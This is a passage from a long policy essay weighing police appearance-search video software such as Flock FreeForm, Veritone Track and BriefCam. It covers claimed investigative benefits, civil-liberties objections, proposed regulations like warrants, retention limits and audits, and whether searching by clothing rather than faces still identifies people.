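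The company advertises that Track works "without using biometric data", reasoning that people can change their clothes but a face is permanent. Track also does not let users search by skin color, although a spokesperson said the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart. Gacek calls Track a "culling tool" for picking out the useful parts of video that investigators already have, not for general surveillance.

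This may protect people whom the police have no other way to name, but it does less for someone they have already identified. Gacek told StateScoop that customers trying to find people involved in riots generally knew who those people were and wanted to locate them in a large amount of footage. In that situation, the police already have a name and use the software to trace the person's movements. There is a separate dispute about whether movements alone can reveal a name.

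### Clearing suspects and leaving others alone

Investigators also argue that better searches would help innocent people. Steelberg hopes that Track will exonerate people as often as it helps catch them. A recording can clear a suspect by placing them somewhere else, and a search across many cameras makes such a recording easier to find, but somebody still has to look for it. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* describes how an officer issued a summons to a Colorado driver, Chrisanna Elser, for a package theft after a plate reader recorded her truck nearby. She offered dashcam and doorbell video showing that she was not involved, but the officer declined to watch it. The department dropped the case only after she spent two weeks assembling the evidence herself.

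Donovan argues that a precise search lets officers stop one car and leave uninvolved drivers alone. Before he had plate readers, he writes, officers who heard a radio call about a silver Volkswagen Golf stopped every silver Golf they saw for the rest of the night. He also writes that Flock cannot search for individuals, which is true of its plate readers but not of FreeForm.

The same argument applies to watching recordings. A detective who goes through two hours of street video sees everyone who walked past, while one who searches for a red backpack may see only a few people. A Hartford lieutenant said in Security Today's *Crime-busting Technology* (2019), "We’ve gone from fishing with a net to fishing with a spear." The comparison fits what the detective sees, but the software also indexes people the detective never sees. Because searching is easy, police may also examine footage they would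 otherwise have left alone, as they did with the ten earlier mornings in Hartford.

### Certainty of capture

Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in his August 2026 *Atlantic* essay *In Defense of Flock* that cameras reduce crime by helping police catch offenders. He reasons that offenders in prison cannot commit further crimes on the street, and that others may hold back because they expect to be caught. He concludes that cameras can make criminal justice "both fairer and less punitive".

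More certain capture could allow milder punishment. Suppose a burglar has a 10% chance of being caught and would then serve ten months, for an average penalty of one month per burglary. If the chance of capture rises to 20%, a five-month sentence gives the same average. Even some of Lehman's opponents accept that more certain capture deters crime. Fox (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Digital Panopticon*, calls this a foundational principle of criminology but argues that the deterrence does not justify the loss of liberty.

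Deterrence depends on what offenders believe. Lehman opens with a San Francisco rapper and convicted felon who says plate readers have made crime there inconvenient, and Donovan quotes a London rapper who also worries about them. Lehman's stronger evidence comes from studies of ordinary cameras abroad, in which cameras were associated with reductions in crime of about 19% in Medellín, 25% in Stockholm's subway stations and 20% in parts of Montevideo. Techdirt's *Area (Atlantic) Columnist Decides Now Is The Time To Start Defending Flock*, a hostile reply, objects especially to another study from China, where the state controls the crime figures.

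Reason Foundation makes a more important objection, that these studies measured the effect of visible cameras and do not show what a searchable database adds. Lehman concedes that the two differ and says only that plate readers "probably" reduce crime. His argument is weaker for appearance search because street cameras are already visible, so the software would deter more crime only if offenders knew about it and thought it would find them. Offenders who know about it can also try to evade it by changing jackets, which is easier than changing cars.

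### Testing the claims

Much of this case rests on factual claims that researchers could test:

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Software saves time without losing evidence | Give two teams the same footage, one with the software, and compare their hours and the correct clips they find |
| It works without a face or plate | Measure precision and recall on footage in which neither is visible |
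| Officers see fewer bystanders | Count the people each team views, including those in extra searches that the software makes practical |
| It clears innocent people | Count the cases in which a search ruled out a suspect |
| It makes capture more certain | Compare the share of crimes solved in similar places with and without the software |
| Avoiding faces protects privacy | Measure how often a search without faces leads to a person's name |

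Investigators' own accounts conflict on whether the software merely speeds up what officers may already do by hand. O'Hare told NBC Connecticut that his team could not have found half of what it found without the technology, and BriefCam's brochure advertises solutions to crimes that Hartford could never have solved before. If those statements are true, the search is more useful than a faster way to watch video, but its supporters can't defend it as only that. Evidence about the software's abilities can't settle whether police have a legal right to search public footage, which is for courts and legislatures to decide, or how much privacy a solved burglary is worth.

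## The case civil-liberties groups make

Opponents of these searches generally accept that they will help solve some crimes. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, told MIT Technology Review that Veritone's Track would "no doubt" do so, and in the same interview called it a "potentially authoritarian technology". Opponents object to the record that makes such a search possible, because it covers everyone who passed a camera.

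In *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance*, De Dora and Villegas Bravo (2026), who work for the digital-rights groups Access Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argue that a searchable history of people's whereabouts would undermine privacy in public even if the technology were flawless. They write mainly about license plate readers, but their argument also applies to appearance search to the extent that such a search can follow one person over time.

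### Lost obscurity

*The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019), an ACLU report, begins with a 1980s convenience-store camera wired to a videocassette recorder in the back room. Customers knew that it recorded them, but they also knew that nobody was likely to look at the tape unless something dramatic happened. There are far more cameras now, yet nobody watches most of what they record, because the work is tedious and the recordings belong to many different owners. Stanley calls people's recorded movements "practically obscure", borrowing a phrase from a 1989 Supreme Court decision.

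He argues that the expense of watching people has protected them, and that software removes that expense. If he is right, a city that adds search software to its old cameras takes away a protection, even if it installs nothing new on the street.

The premise about cost is well supported. Stanley (2025) estimates in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* that one of Google's general-purpose models can analyze video for roughly 10 cents an hour. At that price, the university with 3,000 cameras could use software to analyze a full day of recordings for about $7,200, instead of employing 9,000 people.

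Stanley (2019) points out that the software can also make recordings from ordinary cameras searchable years after someone walked past the camera. Jake Laperruque works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group. In *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow Even More* (2026), he expects police to be able to search camera networks for any vehicle, object or person as easily as people now search for words in a text file.

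Nathan Wessler, an ACLU attorney, told MIT Technology Review that Track gives police "a capability that no cop ever had before". Supporters answer that detectives could always watch the tape, but Wessler said Track does more than speed up that work. Sergeant O'Hare said Hartford could not have found half of what it found without the software, which he meant as praise but which supports Wessler's point. But obscurity also protects people who commit crimes, so opponents still have to explain why everyone else needs it.

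### Collection before suspicion

One argument is that the state should have some reason to suspect people before it gathers information about them. Indexing all footage in advance violates this principle because it lets police go back through the movements of people whom nobody suspected at the time. On this view, indexing everyone is wrong even if police run very few searches.

In *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for EPIC, Agaro (2025) objects to a dragnet that "treats everyone as a suspect". She writes about live face recognition in New Orleans, where a nonprofit called Project NOLA ran more than 200 cameras, but adds that the network can also track clothing, cars and bikes. Her objection to dragnet collection also applies to an appearance index.

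Opponents often use thought experiments to illustrate this collection. Stanley (2025), in *Flock’s Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*, imagines police officers on every block who write detailed notes each time you pass, including what you are wearing and what your T-shirt or tattoo says. Privacy International's *Protecting Civic Spaces* asks readers to imagine giving the police their photograph, contacts, health records and messages before every march or religious event. Stanley's example is closer to appearance search, because cameras don't collect health records or messages.

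In his reply to Lehman for the Cato Institute, Fox imagines police pointing a high-resolution camera at Lehman's front door. The camera would deter burglars, but it would also show when Lehman walks his dog and when his children leave for school. Fox is arguing against license plate readers, though his example is about video. Where cameras are dense enough, software might reconstruct much of the same routine from several cameras that nobody aimed at the house. That would weaken one reply Lehman could make, that he defends cameras on public roads and none of them watches one family's home.

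It is still unclear whether an entry harms anyone if nobody looks it up. Stanley's 2019 report argues that people fear the consequences of being watched more than the watching itself, which is why they speak freely to a doctor or priest. He says this is also why monitoring by a computer can be as frightening as monitoring by a person. But his argument also suggests that an entry does little harm if the software deletes it after a week and nobody has searched for it. An opponent can answer that people can't know which entries police will look up. Deletion may not remove the risk either, since De Dora and Villegas Bravo note that police can export Flock's plate data and keep it past the company's limit.

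### Everyone who fits the description

If 200 men with red backpacks passed the cameras and one committed a robbery, a perfect search would still return the other 199, whom police had no reason to examine except for what they were carrying. Opponents conclude that such searches make ordinary belongings a reason for suspicion. EFF warns that police may investigate or arrest "the wrong hooded and backpacked suspect". It also notes that sorting people into men, women and children can misclassify transgender, nonbinary and disabled people, which may lead to misguided investigations.

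Police have always worked from descriptions. Ned Donovan's fellow officers, for example, used to stop every silver Golf they saw. A video search works on a larger scale because it can cover a whole city over several weeks, whereas a radio call affects the people who meet an officer that night.

Description search also lets users ask for traits that have nothing to do with a crime. In his March 2025 post, Stanley gives the example of someone requesting an alert if "a Black man enters the neighborhood". *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* (Matthew Cavedon and Laura Bondank-Harmon, 2026) gives a fictional example in which a woman drives to a peaceful protest in Chicago and a plate reader triggers a live alert about her car because of a bumper sticker that supports immigrants. Laperruque notes that officers have searched Flock's images for people with Trump flags and bumper stickers,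 so supporters of either party could have reason to worry.

### Deterrence of lawful conduct

EFF predicts that people who attend political or religious gatherings will fear being tracked and punished. This argument has a factual premise, that people stay away from lawful activities when they know police can find them afterwards. Its moral premise is that protests, clinics and worship are too important for the state to discourage people from attending. If both premises are true, the software does harm even when nobody runs a search.

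Stanley's 2019 report supports the factual premise mainly with imagined scenes. In one, security staff ban a young man from a shopping mall after a camera records him dropping a receipt, and his friends begin to dress more conservatively. This scene involves live monitoring with immediate consequences. Retrospective search probably has a weaker effect, because the consequences come later and many people do not know software can search the footage.

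Studies of how people react to surveillance give the premise some support, although most concern phones or the internet. Karpa (2026) ran a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Reminding a randomly chosen group of government surveillance before they answered reduced responses to sensitive questions by about three percentage points. An assurance of privacy had no effect. Random assignment makes it likely that the reminder caused the reduction. However, everyone in the survey already lived under that government, so the experiment measured only the effect of a reminder. The full effect of surveillance could be larger.

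*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) describes two changes in online behavior outside the laboratory. Traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately after the June 2013 revelations about the US National Security Agency's online surveillance. The government had not become less tolerant or made its punishments harsher, so awareness of the surveillance is the likely cause. In Hong Kong, Twitter users deleted accounts and old posts after a new national security law. That law also increased the punishment for dissent, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to surveillance.

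ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites two more studies. In a 2013 survey by the PEN American Center, writers reported avoiding sensitive topics because of government surveillance. A 2016 study from Wayne State University found that people were less likely to speak out online if they knew of surveillance and thought it unjustified, even when the political climate favored their views.

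ASIS International also quotes a Brooklyn imam who said people told him they would pray at home because of the police camera outside the mosque. His account is closer to the subject because it concerns a camera and lawful conduct in a public place, but it is secondhand and comes from one mosque. Like Lehman's evidence on crime, it does not show what a searchable archive adds to the effect of a visible camera.

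Chinese cities with more facial-recognition capacity have had fewer protests, but this doesn't prove that the technology caused the difference. The finding is also about facial recognition in a country that punishes dissent, so it may not apply to other kinds of video search or to other countries.

The evidence about clinics is mostly reports of fear. Stanley wrote in an August 2025 post that an abortion-rights group had told 404 Media that calls to its hotline revealed "an overwhelming fear" among women of being tracked by the state. Stanley does not say how many avoided care as a result, and the surveillance discussed in the post is mainly license-plate reading.

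Some people adapt instead of staying away. *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (2025) reports that a scandal over undercover policing discouraged some activists and led others to tighten their security. Students at American campus protests have worn masks and keffiyehs to hide from cameras, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes protests*. Masks help less against appearance search than against facial recognition.

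*Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) describes interviews with Ugandan protesters, all of whom assumed they were under extensive surveillance. One had changed phones three times after hearing strange noises on the line. They had protested anyway, but interviews with protesters cannot show how many other people stayed at home.

Supporters can't easily dismiss the deterrence argument, because Lehman also uses deterrence to explain why cameras reduce crime. People may likewise avoid a clinic or an immigration protest if they expect trouble for going. Those who expect none have less reason to stay away, so the effect probably falls mainly on people who distrust the police or face some legal risk.

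A direct test would compare attendance at such places before and after residents learn that police have bought appearance search, and use similar cities without the tool as a control. Fear alone may also be insufficient grounds for a lawsuit. Valeska (2021), in *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance*, notes that in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue over an Army surveillance program on the basis of a "subjective 'chill'".

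### Expanding use

Police often justify buying these tools by citing murders and missing children. Once a department has paid for one, each additional search costs very little, and police can use the software to look for people who litter as easily as for murderers. Opponents conclude that a city should consider everything police might later do with the tool, not only the reason they gave for buying it. Stanley said in August 2025 that mass surveillance "always expands beyond the uses for which it is initially justified".

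His evidence comes from Flock's license plate readers. Local officers have searched the network on behalf of federal immigration authorities, and an officer in Texas searched nationwide for a woman who had given herself an abortion. EFF found hundreds of plate searches related to protests in 2025, including at least 38 by police in Tulsa, Oklahoma.

By August 2025, Flock had also announced short video clips and live feeds from its license-plate readers (LPRs), and it planned connections to data brokers so that police could "jump from LPR to person." Another Flock service scans the movements of all vehicles in its data for suspicious patterns. The ACLU describes this as a change from investigating vehicles police were already interested in to generating suspicion.

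Stanley's 2019 report also raises concerns about minor offenses, such as parking for 30 seconds after a meter expires or crossing an empty street against the light at 3 a.m. Police rarely enforce such rules because it isn't worth anyone's time. Video analytics could record every violation, and officials could use the record to bully people who later challenge them. These are predictions, and the report gives no case in which police used appearance search this way.

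Flock's history makes expansion plausible for appearance search, since the same company sells both kinds of search to the same agencies. But the claim that uses always expand is too strong. De Dora and Villegas Bravo count more than 130 cities that have ended their contracts with Flock, and Laperruque notes that public opposition ended the live face-recognition program in New Orleans. Some expansion may also be welcome. If police recover a resident's stolen bicycle using software the city bought to solve murders, the resident might not mind. Opponents therefore need to show that the law can't keep the searches within limits, or that the additional uses do more harm than good.

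### "Nothing in public is private"

Opponents argue that software can connect many moments into a record of someone's life, which goes far beyond the single moment that a bystander sees and usually forgets. Supporters argue that nobody loses privacy when software finds a moment any bystander could have seen. The courts have partly accepted the opponents' reasoning. According to Stanley's 2019 report, a majority of Supreme Court justices agreed in 2012 that tracking a car continuously for 28 days violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads.

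Michael Froomkin (2015), a law professor at the University of Miami, compares mass surveillance to pollution. The exhaust from one car does little damage, but a whole city's traffic can make people ill. Similarly, one camera may do little harm while many together do a lot. He proposes privacy impact notices modelled on environmental law, so that the public can debate a surveillance project with a better idea of its effects.

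People also have little choice about being recorded. The law requires drivers to display a license plate. Pedestrians can change their clothes, but Wessler points out that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter presents the same profile every day.

The supporters' reply is much more convincing for narrow searches than for searches that cover hundreds of cameras and several weeks. A detective who checks one corner for ten minutes around the time of a robbery learns little more than a witness standing there could have reported.

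### From objection to ban

*Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (Ferguson, 2022) describes three responses to police surveillance technology: trust the police with it, regulate it, or ban it because reform cannot work. The arguments above are reasons not to rely on trust. To justify a ban, opponents also need to show that regulation would fail.

Fox argues that audit logs record violations only after they have happened, and EFF maintains that new product features cannot make mass surveillance safe. Agaro reports that New Orleans police violated the city's existing limits on face recognition, and argues that the council should not respond by giving the police more authority.

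The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net makes a similar complaint about France in *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful*. It says the national police had used BriefCam since 2015 and the gendarmerie since 2017 without declaring it, and that the data-protection authority then accepted its use in judicial investigations. The group took the town of Moirans to court and won an order for it to stop using the software. The group considers such software "ineffective" and illegal, and believes its main purpose is to control people in public spaces. The announcement gives no figures to show that the software is ineffective.

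The opponents differ in what they discuss and in how much they want to prohibit:

| Author or group | Main technology discussed | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley, ACLU (2019) | Video analytics | No mass surveillance, and only narrow uses that elected legislators have approved |
| EFF | Search by appearance, face or plate | Laws that go further than bans on face recognition |
| La Quadrature du Net | Search by appearance or face | An immediate end to its use by French towns |
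| Agaro, EPIC | Live face recognition | The return of New Orleans's 2020 ban on police use |
| Fox, Cato Institute | Plate readers | An end to federal funding, and a right to sue vendors over errors |
| Laperruque | Plate readers and video search | Fewer camera networks and strict limits overseen by judges |

Even if regulation would fail, opponents still have to show that a ban is worth the crimes it would leave unsolved. Fox argues that a free society must accept some risk, since the only way to prevent all crime would be to confine everybody. Lehman could agree that safety can't be the only goal and still support cameras, and Fox's example doesn't settle how many unsolved shootings a city should accept for the sake of privacy. Stanley acknowledges that some Americans weigh these values and decide that they want plate readers, and he calls such disagreement "inevitable in a democratic society".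 In his 2019 report, he recommends requiring police to get approval from an elected legislature, after public debate, before they use video analytics at all.

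## The case for allowing it under strict rules

Some scholars and policy groups share many of the opponents' concerns but prefer rules to a ban. The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school that drafts model laws, complains that people often present police technology as "a stark choice between embracing or outright banning". It would first determine whether a tool can benefit society and how to remove or reduce the harm.

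A detective can use the same software to search ten minutes of footage from one corner or to trace someone's movements over a month. The harm depends mostly on how much footage police search, why they search it, and who oversees them, all of which legislators can regulate. If the rules work, they can prevent harmful searches while still allowing useful ones that a ban would prohibit.

The free-market R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* describes hypothetical software that scans a crowd's faces through body cameras, a drone and a shop's security camera, then flags two suspects for arrest. This could save lives at an airport facing a serious terrorist threat, but it is far more troubling at a political protest in a park. According to the news report *AI-powered police body cameras are renewing privacy and bias concerns*, the study recommends requiring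 warrants for face recognition, raising accuracy thresholds, limiting retention and conducting regular audits.

The Policing Project's *Our Framework* covers police AI in general and divides its uses into three groups. It would prohibit intrusive uses that have no legitimate police purpose, such as inferring someone's religion. It would require a warrant for intrusive uses that do have one, such as tracking a person's movements over time. Police could do the rest without a warrant, under other safeguards. The group called this a "beta" version in its *AI Governance Framework* (2025) and expects to revise it substantially. Specific numbers are instead in the group's *Model Statute Authorizing and Regulating the Use of Automated License Plate Readers*, which concerns vehicles. Much of the statute would also work for appearance search, but some of it depends on having a plate to read.

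### Which searches police may run

Requiring a warrant prevents officers from reconstructing anyone's movements on a hunch, because they must first convince a judge. The model statute lets police search plate records near a crime scene without a warrant but requires one to track a vehicle's movements over time. In an emergency, police may track the vehicle without a warrant if they have probable cause and record what the emergency was. Washington and Colorado already require a warrant or court order for tracking by face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Consequences of lax privacy, security of AI in policing looms large*.

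However, a warrant comes too late to stop the indexing. Ferguson points out in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* that the software must have recorded everyone's shirts before police can find one red shirt. A warrant can also be too broad. The model statute requires probable cause that the data is relevant to an investigation, and a detective looking for a robber could argue that a whole city's recordings are relevant because the robber appears somewhere in them.

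Courts have not settled how specific such a warrant must be. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that obtaining data on phone locations near a crime scene was a search. The justices did not decide whether the warrant was specific enough, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen reports that the trial court had concluded it probably was not.

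Rules can limit searches to a list of purposes, mainly the investigation of serious crimes. The model statute allows investigative searches of plate data only for felonies, violent crimes, terrorism, outstanding felony warrants, missing or endangered people, and lost or stolen vehicles. This addresses the fear that police will buy a tool to investigate murders and then use it for offenses like littering. But the drafters note that some states classify minor offenses as felonies, so the list would allow searches for those offenses too. It also doesn't prevent excessive searches in serious cases.

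Limits on area and time protect people who were nowhere near the crime, and a smaller search also tends to return fewer lookalikes. The model statute lets police search any reader within "a 0.5 square mile radius" of the scene. This phrase confuses area with distance, so it could mean a circle of half a square mile, which extends about 0.4 miles from the scene, or a half-mile radius, which encloses almost 0.8 square miles. Police may search farther away if they reasonably suspect that a particular reader recorded the vehicle.

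Once officers know which vehicle they want, they can check whether it was near the scene up to six hours before or after the crime. A search for an unknown vehicle near the scene has no such window, so only the retention period and the officer's written reasons limit how far back it can go. A city that adapted the statute for video would need to add a time window, because a search for someone in a red shirt usually starts with an unknown person.

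Bans on searching by race, religion or political signs address requests like Stanley's example of an alert for a Black man entering a neighborhood. The framework would let a regulator suspend any use that targets people by race or religion, unless the trait is part of a specific suspect description. It would also bar agencies from buying software that gives weight to such traits, or to proxies such as a head covering, except for a non-discriminatory purpose. The exception for suspect descriptions is hard to avoid because witnesses do mention race, but it allows broad searches by race when a witness remembers little else.

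Political signs need their own rule. The model statute forbids police to use plate readers to identify people at lawful protests or religious services, but that ban does not clearly cover a search for a candidate's bumper sticker on an ordinary street. Query by example is also hard to regulate this way because the user types no words. Veritone's software uses skin tone to tell people apart, so searching with a picture of a suspect may bring up people of similar skin color even if the search menu has no field for race.

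### How long police keep the data and who else gets it

Short retention limits how much of a person's past police can examine. The model statute allows 30 days, and the Policing Project's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2024), a guide for legislators, suggests seven. Existing state limits range from three minutes in New Hampshire to 150 days in Arkansas and years in some other states.

The rule does little if it covers only the video, because an agency can cheaply keep the index for years. The model statute therefore applies to all data that plate readers capture or extract, including vehicle attributes and metadata. The ACLU's *Local Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) also covers data "derived, or inferred" from the system, such as a vehicle's make and color. A law for video should name the labels, the embeddings and the saved crops.

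Deletion can also destroy evidence that would have cleared a suspect. To prevent this, the Policing Project proposes a data trust, an independent body that controls access to older records. Under the model statute, police delete their own copy but may first send the data to the state attorney general, who keeps it for a year and releases it only under a warrant. This makes it harder for police to browse old records, but everyone's movements remain on file for that year.

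Limits on sharing address the risk that another agency will ignore the rules of the city that collected the data. The model statute generally requires a written request about a specific case and a public agreement that binds the recipient to the sender's rules. If the recipient breaks them, sharing must stop. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) would also require a warrant before plate data leaves the state. But the model statute allows continuous sharing between agencies within 50 miles, which could include dozens of departments in a large metropolitan area.

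Privately owned cameras need similar limits, since police could otherwise use them to avoid the restrictions on police cameras. The Policing Project would let police use private plate readers for up to 24 hours in any 30 days, or for up to seven days if someone faces a serious risk of death or injury. Longer access would require public notice and a hearing. Such limits would matter even more for video, because shops and residents own so many of the cameras.

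### Reasons and audits

Requiring officers to enter a case number and a reason makes them connect each search to an investigation, which should discourage them from looking up a former partner or a neighbor. Some users of plate readers type only "investigation" as their reason, so the Policing Project would require a short account of the offense and a specific reason for each place and time searched. An officer can still invent a reason, and some legitimate searches begin before a case number exists.

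An audit log lets someone else later check the reasons given for a search. The model statute requires the state attorney general to audit every agency each year and publish the results. An agency with a pattern of substantial violations must stop using plate readers until it corrects the problem. The broader framework adds protection for whistleblowers and fines for officers who use a system for personal purposes. But a yearly audit may find a violation months after the harm, and it depends on auditors being able to recognize a false reason.

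### Before an arrest and in court

Corroboration means that police need other evidence before they arrest someone the software has found. R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) describes a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail because a false face recognition match linked her to frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. People tend to defer to computers, so investigators can trust a clothing match too much as well.

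For plate readers, the model statute requires an officer to compare a vehicle's plate with the one in the alert before stopping the vehicle. An appearance match has no equivalent check. An officer who confirms that the man is wearing a red shirt only repeats what the software found. Useful corroboration has to come from something other than his appearance, such as stolen goods or phone records. The Policing Project suggests that products should show how confident the software is, though officers might mistake a similarity score for the probability that they have the right man.

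Disclosure lets the defense challenge the search, which matters even if prosecutors never use the result at trial. If a search finds someone who closely resembles the robber and police show a witness that person's photograph, the witness may pick that person, and the jury will hear only about the witness's identification. The framework would require police to tell everyone they arrest, including people prosecutors never charge, that they used such a system. Defense lawyers could also obtain source code and test documents under a protective order when these are relevant to whether the evidence is admissible. But people who appeared in the results and were not arrested would not learn about the search.

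### Before the purchase

An impact assessment requires an agency to state the purpose of the tool, show that the tool works for that purpose, and set out the expected benefits and drawbacks, including the loss of privacy. This is meant to keep cities from buying software because of the vendor's stories. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) calls for independent validation and for contracts that let an agency audit the system and end the agreement. In Britain, the civil-liberties group Liberty wants the government to fund new police tools only if the police force shows that the tools are effective, safe and compatible with people's rights.

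An assessment can at least put a definite statement on record. For example, NYPD's *Overt Audiovisual Recording Devices* (2026), a published impact and use policy, states that these devices do not use video analytics or face recognition. Weighing the benefits against the drawbacks is harder, and the Policing Project acknowledges that there is no agreed method.

A public vote gives residents a say in whether police may use the tool at all. Under the model statute, a local agency needs express permission from its legislature, after a chance for public comment, and a city may also prohibit plate readers. The drafters note that subscription software can gain new features after the vote. FreeForm, for example, first searched for vehicles and now also searches for people. The Toronto Police Services Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* addresses this by covering approved tools that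 police want to use for a new purpose. However, a vote can't protect a minority group if the majority is willing to have that group watched.

### One robbery under all twelve rules

Suppose a man in a red shirt robs a shop at Fourth and Main at 2 p.m. A detective could search for red shirts on the six nearest cameras between 1:30 and 2:30, or on all 200 cameras in the city over the past month, hoping to find out where the robber lives. At the earlier estimate of two million tracks a day from 200 cameras, the corner search covers about 2,500 tracks and the citywide search covers 60 million. If one track in 100 shows a red shirt, the corner search returns 25 results and the citywide search returns 600,000.

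| Safeguard | Corner, one hour | Whole city, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | Unnecessary this close to the scene | Necessary, and a judge may refuse it as too broad |
| Serious crimes | Robbery qualifies | Robbery qualifies |
| Area and time | Within the limits | Far outside them |
| Retention | No obstacle if police act promptly | A seven-day limit leaves only a week to search |
| Race, religion, politics | No obstacle to searching for a plain red shirt | No obstacle, unless the shirt carries a political slogan |
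| Case number and reason | Easy to supply | The detective must justify every camera and every day |
| Audit log | A routine entry | An entry that an auditor should question |
| Sharing | The nearby cameras are enough | Cameras outside the city need a separate request |
| Defense disclosure | A lawyer can review 25 other possible matches | A lawyer cannot review 600,000 |
| Corroboration | Presence near the scene helps, but police still need more | A red shirt across town proves almost nothing |
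| Impact assessment | Probably covers this use | Should treat it as a separate use with higher privacy costs |
| Public vote | Probably what the city council had in mind | Needs explicit permission |

The limits on area and time are the main rules that distinguish the two searches, and police can exceed those limits with a warrant if they can justify doing so. The list of crimes makes no difference because both searches concern the same robbery.

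A request that falls between these two is harder to decide. Suppose the detective finds the robber on a corner camera and uses that image to follow him across the city for the next three hours, much as Chicago police followed the two men in the Smollett case. The model statute distinguishes between identifying an unknown vehicle, which police may do without a warrant, and tracking one. But detectives who search for a person by appearance may have to track him to identify him.

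A legislature could require a warrant for all such searches. It could also let police continue from camera to camera as long as they have reason to believe the next one recorded the robber. This second rule would resemble the statute's exception for distant plate readers. It would be quicker, but it could lead police to the man's home before a judge had seen the case.

### Objections from police and from civil-liberties groups

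Investigators object that rules slow them down when time matters most. The model statute avoids some of this delay by letting police search near the scene, or search the last six hours of plate data for a missing person's car, without a warrant. The Hartford van case shows a more realistic drawback. Once police had the plate, checking the ten previous school days would have counted as tracking and required a warrant. Under a seven-day limit, the department would already have deleted its own records of about half of those mornings. The warrant might have taken only a few hours, but without the deleted records, police could have missed a pattern.

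Small departments may also struggle with the paperwork. The Policing Project proposes standard templates, automatic logging and waivers for tools that closely resemble approved ones. In *ALPR governance*, an article for the police news site Police1, Metcalf gives departments a reason to accept the burden, warning that agencies risk lawsuits, public backlash and the loss of their plate readers if they cannot demonstrate disciplined oversight.

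Civil-liberties groups, by contrast, worry that rules make the system respectable. Once a city has a policy and an auditor, officials can describe the archive as responsibly managed and ask for more cameras. A later council can lengthen the retention period with one vote. Rules may also fail to control what the vendor does. Stanley and Yu argue that a customer could hardly ever discover that a company had broken its promises, because data is so easy to copy without a trace. They cite records from Dunwoody, Georgia, indicating that Flock employees regularly watched live video, including from the pool and gymnastics area of a Jewish community center.

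Supporters of regulation can argue that police already use these systems, so refusing to write rules won't stop their use. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026) found no consistent national framework and only limited, uneven state rules. The Policing Project's model statute would penalize violations by barring courts from using illegally obtained plate data against a defendant and by letting people harmed by a violation sue for at least $10,000.

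The proposed rules don't fully answer Ferguson's objection about the index, because most of them take effect only after the software has recorded everyone. NYU Law's *The Data Justice Act* (2026) would apply tests of necessity and proportionality to the collection of personal data as well as its use. For video, a legislature could forbid indexing until police have an approved request for a particular place and time.

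At the speed Liu and colleagues measured for LOVO, one graphics card could index the six hours of video for the corner search in about 19 minutes. The month of citywide video would take the same card 320 days. A department could rent 320 cards and finish in a day, so the law would still have to limit the search. But for an ordinary robbery, police could wait 19 minutes to index only those six hours, and people who passed only the other 194 cameras would not be in the index.

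## Whether a search without faces still identifies people

Companies that sell appearance search often tell customers that it does not identify anyone. Flock Safety promises on its FreeForm page to cut review time "without facial recognition". Veritone, in *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest*, calls its method "non-PII tracking" (PII is personally identifiable information). But Nathan Wessler of the ACLU told MIT Technology Review that the potential to follow somebody over time through saved video is "pretty equivalent" to face recognition.

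Vendors argue that clothing and build are not biometric data, and that a search without biometric data does not identify people. The first claim may be true, depending on how a particular law defines biometric data. The second is false, because police use license plates, street addresses and card numbers to find out who someone is, and none of these are biometric data. BriefCam is more careful than its competitors on this point and warns customers that they could be "collecting and/or processing personal information on individuals and vehicles".

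"Identify" can also mean picking one person out of a crowd, following that person from camera to camera, or learning the person's name. Appearance search does the first two directly, though not always well, and can help police do the third.

### Picking one person out

In the example of the robbery at Fourth and Main, the one-hour search covered about 2,500 tracks, and 25 of them showed a red shirt. Suppose that one person in 20 also carries a backpack, and that backpacks are equally common among people in red shirts. Adding "backpack" to the search then leaves only one or two tracks:

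2,500 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1.25

Two ordinary details have almost singled out one person, but if the detective searches 200 cameras for a whole day, the same details match about 1,000 of the two million tracks.

This helps explain two statements in a BriefCam blog post that seem to conflict. Goldmeier (2023), in *Appearance Similarity*, writes that where the law prohibits face recognition, appearance search may be "the only way to effectively identify a person or vehicle in video". Goldmeier also concedes that it is "not specific enough to find a specific individual on a university campus". A search of ten minutes of footage from one corridor might well find that individual, because few other people would match the description.

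Appearance search can also pick out people whose faces are too small to recognize. BriefCam's 2025 user guide says the software can classify clothing and bags if the whole figure is at least 64 by 32 pixels. Face recognition needs far more detail.

### Following the person

To follow someone, the software has to recognize the same person on other cameras. Goldmeier describes this as extracting "identity features" from a person, similar to face recognition. The user guide makes the more modest claim that similar people are those who look alike to a human operator, mostly when they wear the same clothes each time. If the person is far away or hard to see, the software relies on cruder properties such as size, color and direction of movement. A trail built this way may therefore be short.

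A trail can still be long and detailed. MIT Technology Review reports that Track's users can add recordings from body cameras, drones, phones, doorbell cameras and public YouTube videos. Veritone advertises the resulting timelines as giving insight into a person's "activities and associations". Police can act on one before they know the person's name. If the timeline shows a man walking through the same station every morning, an officer can wait there and ask him who he is.

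### From a trail to a name

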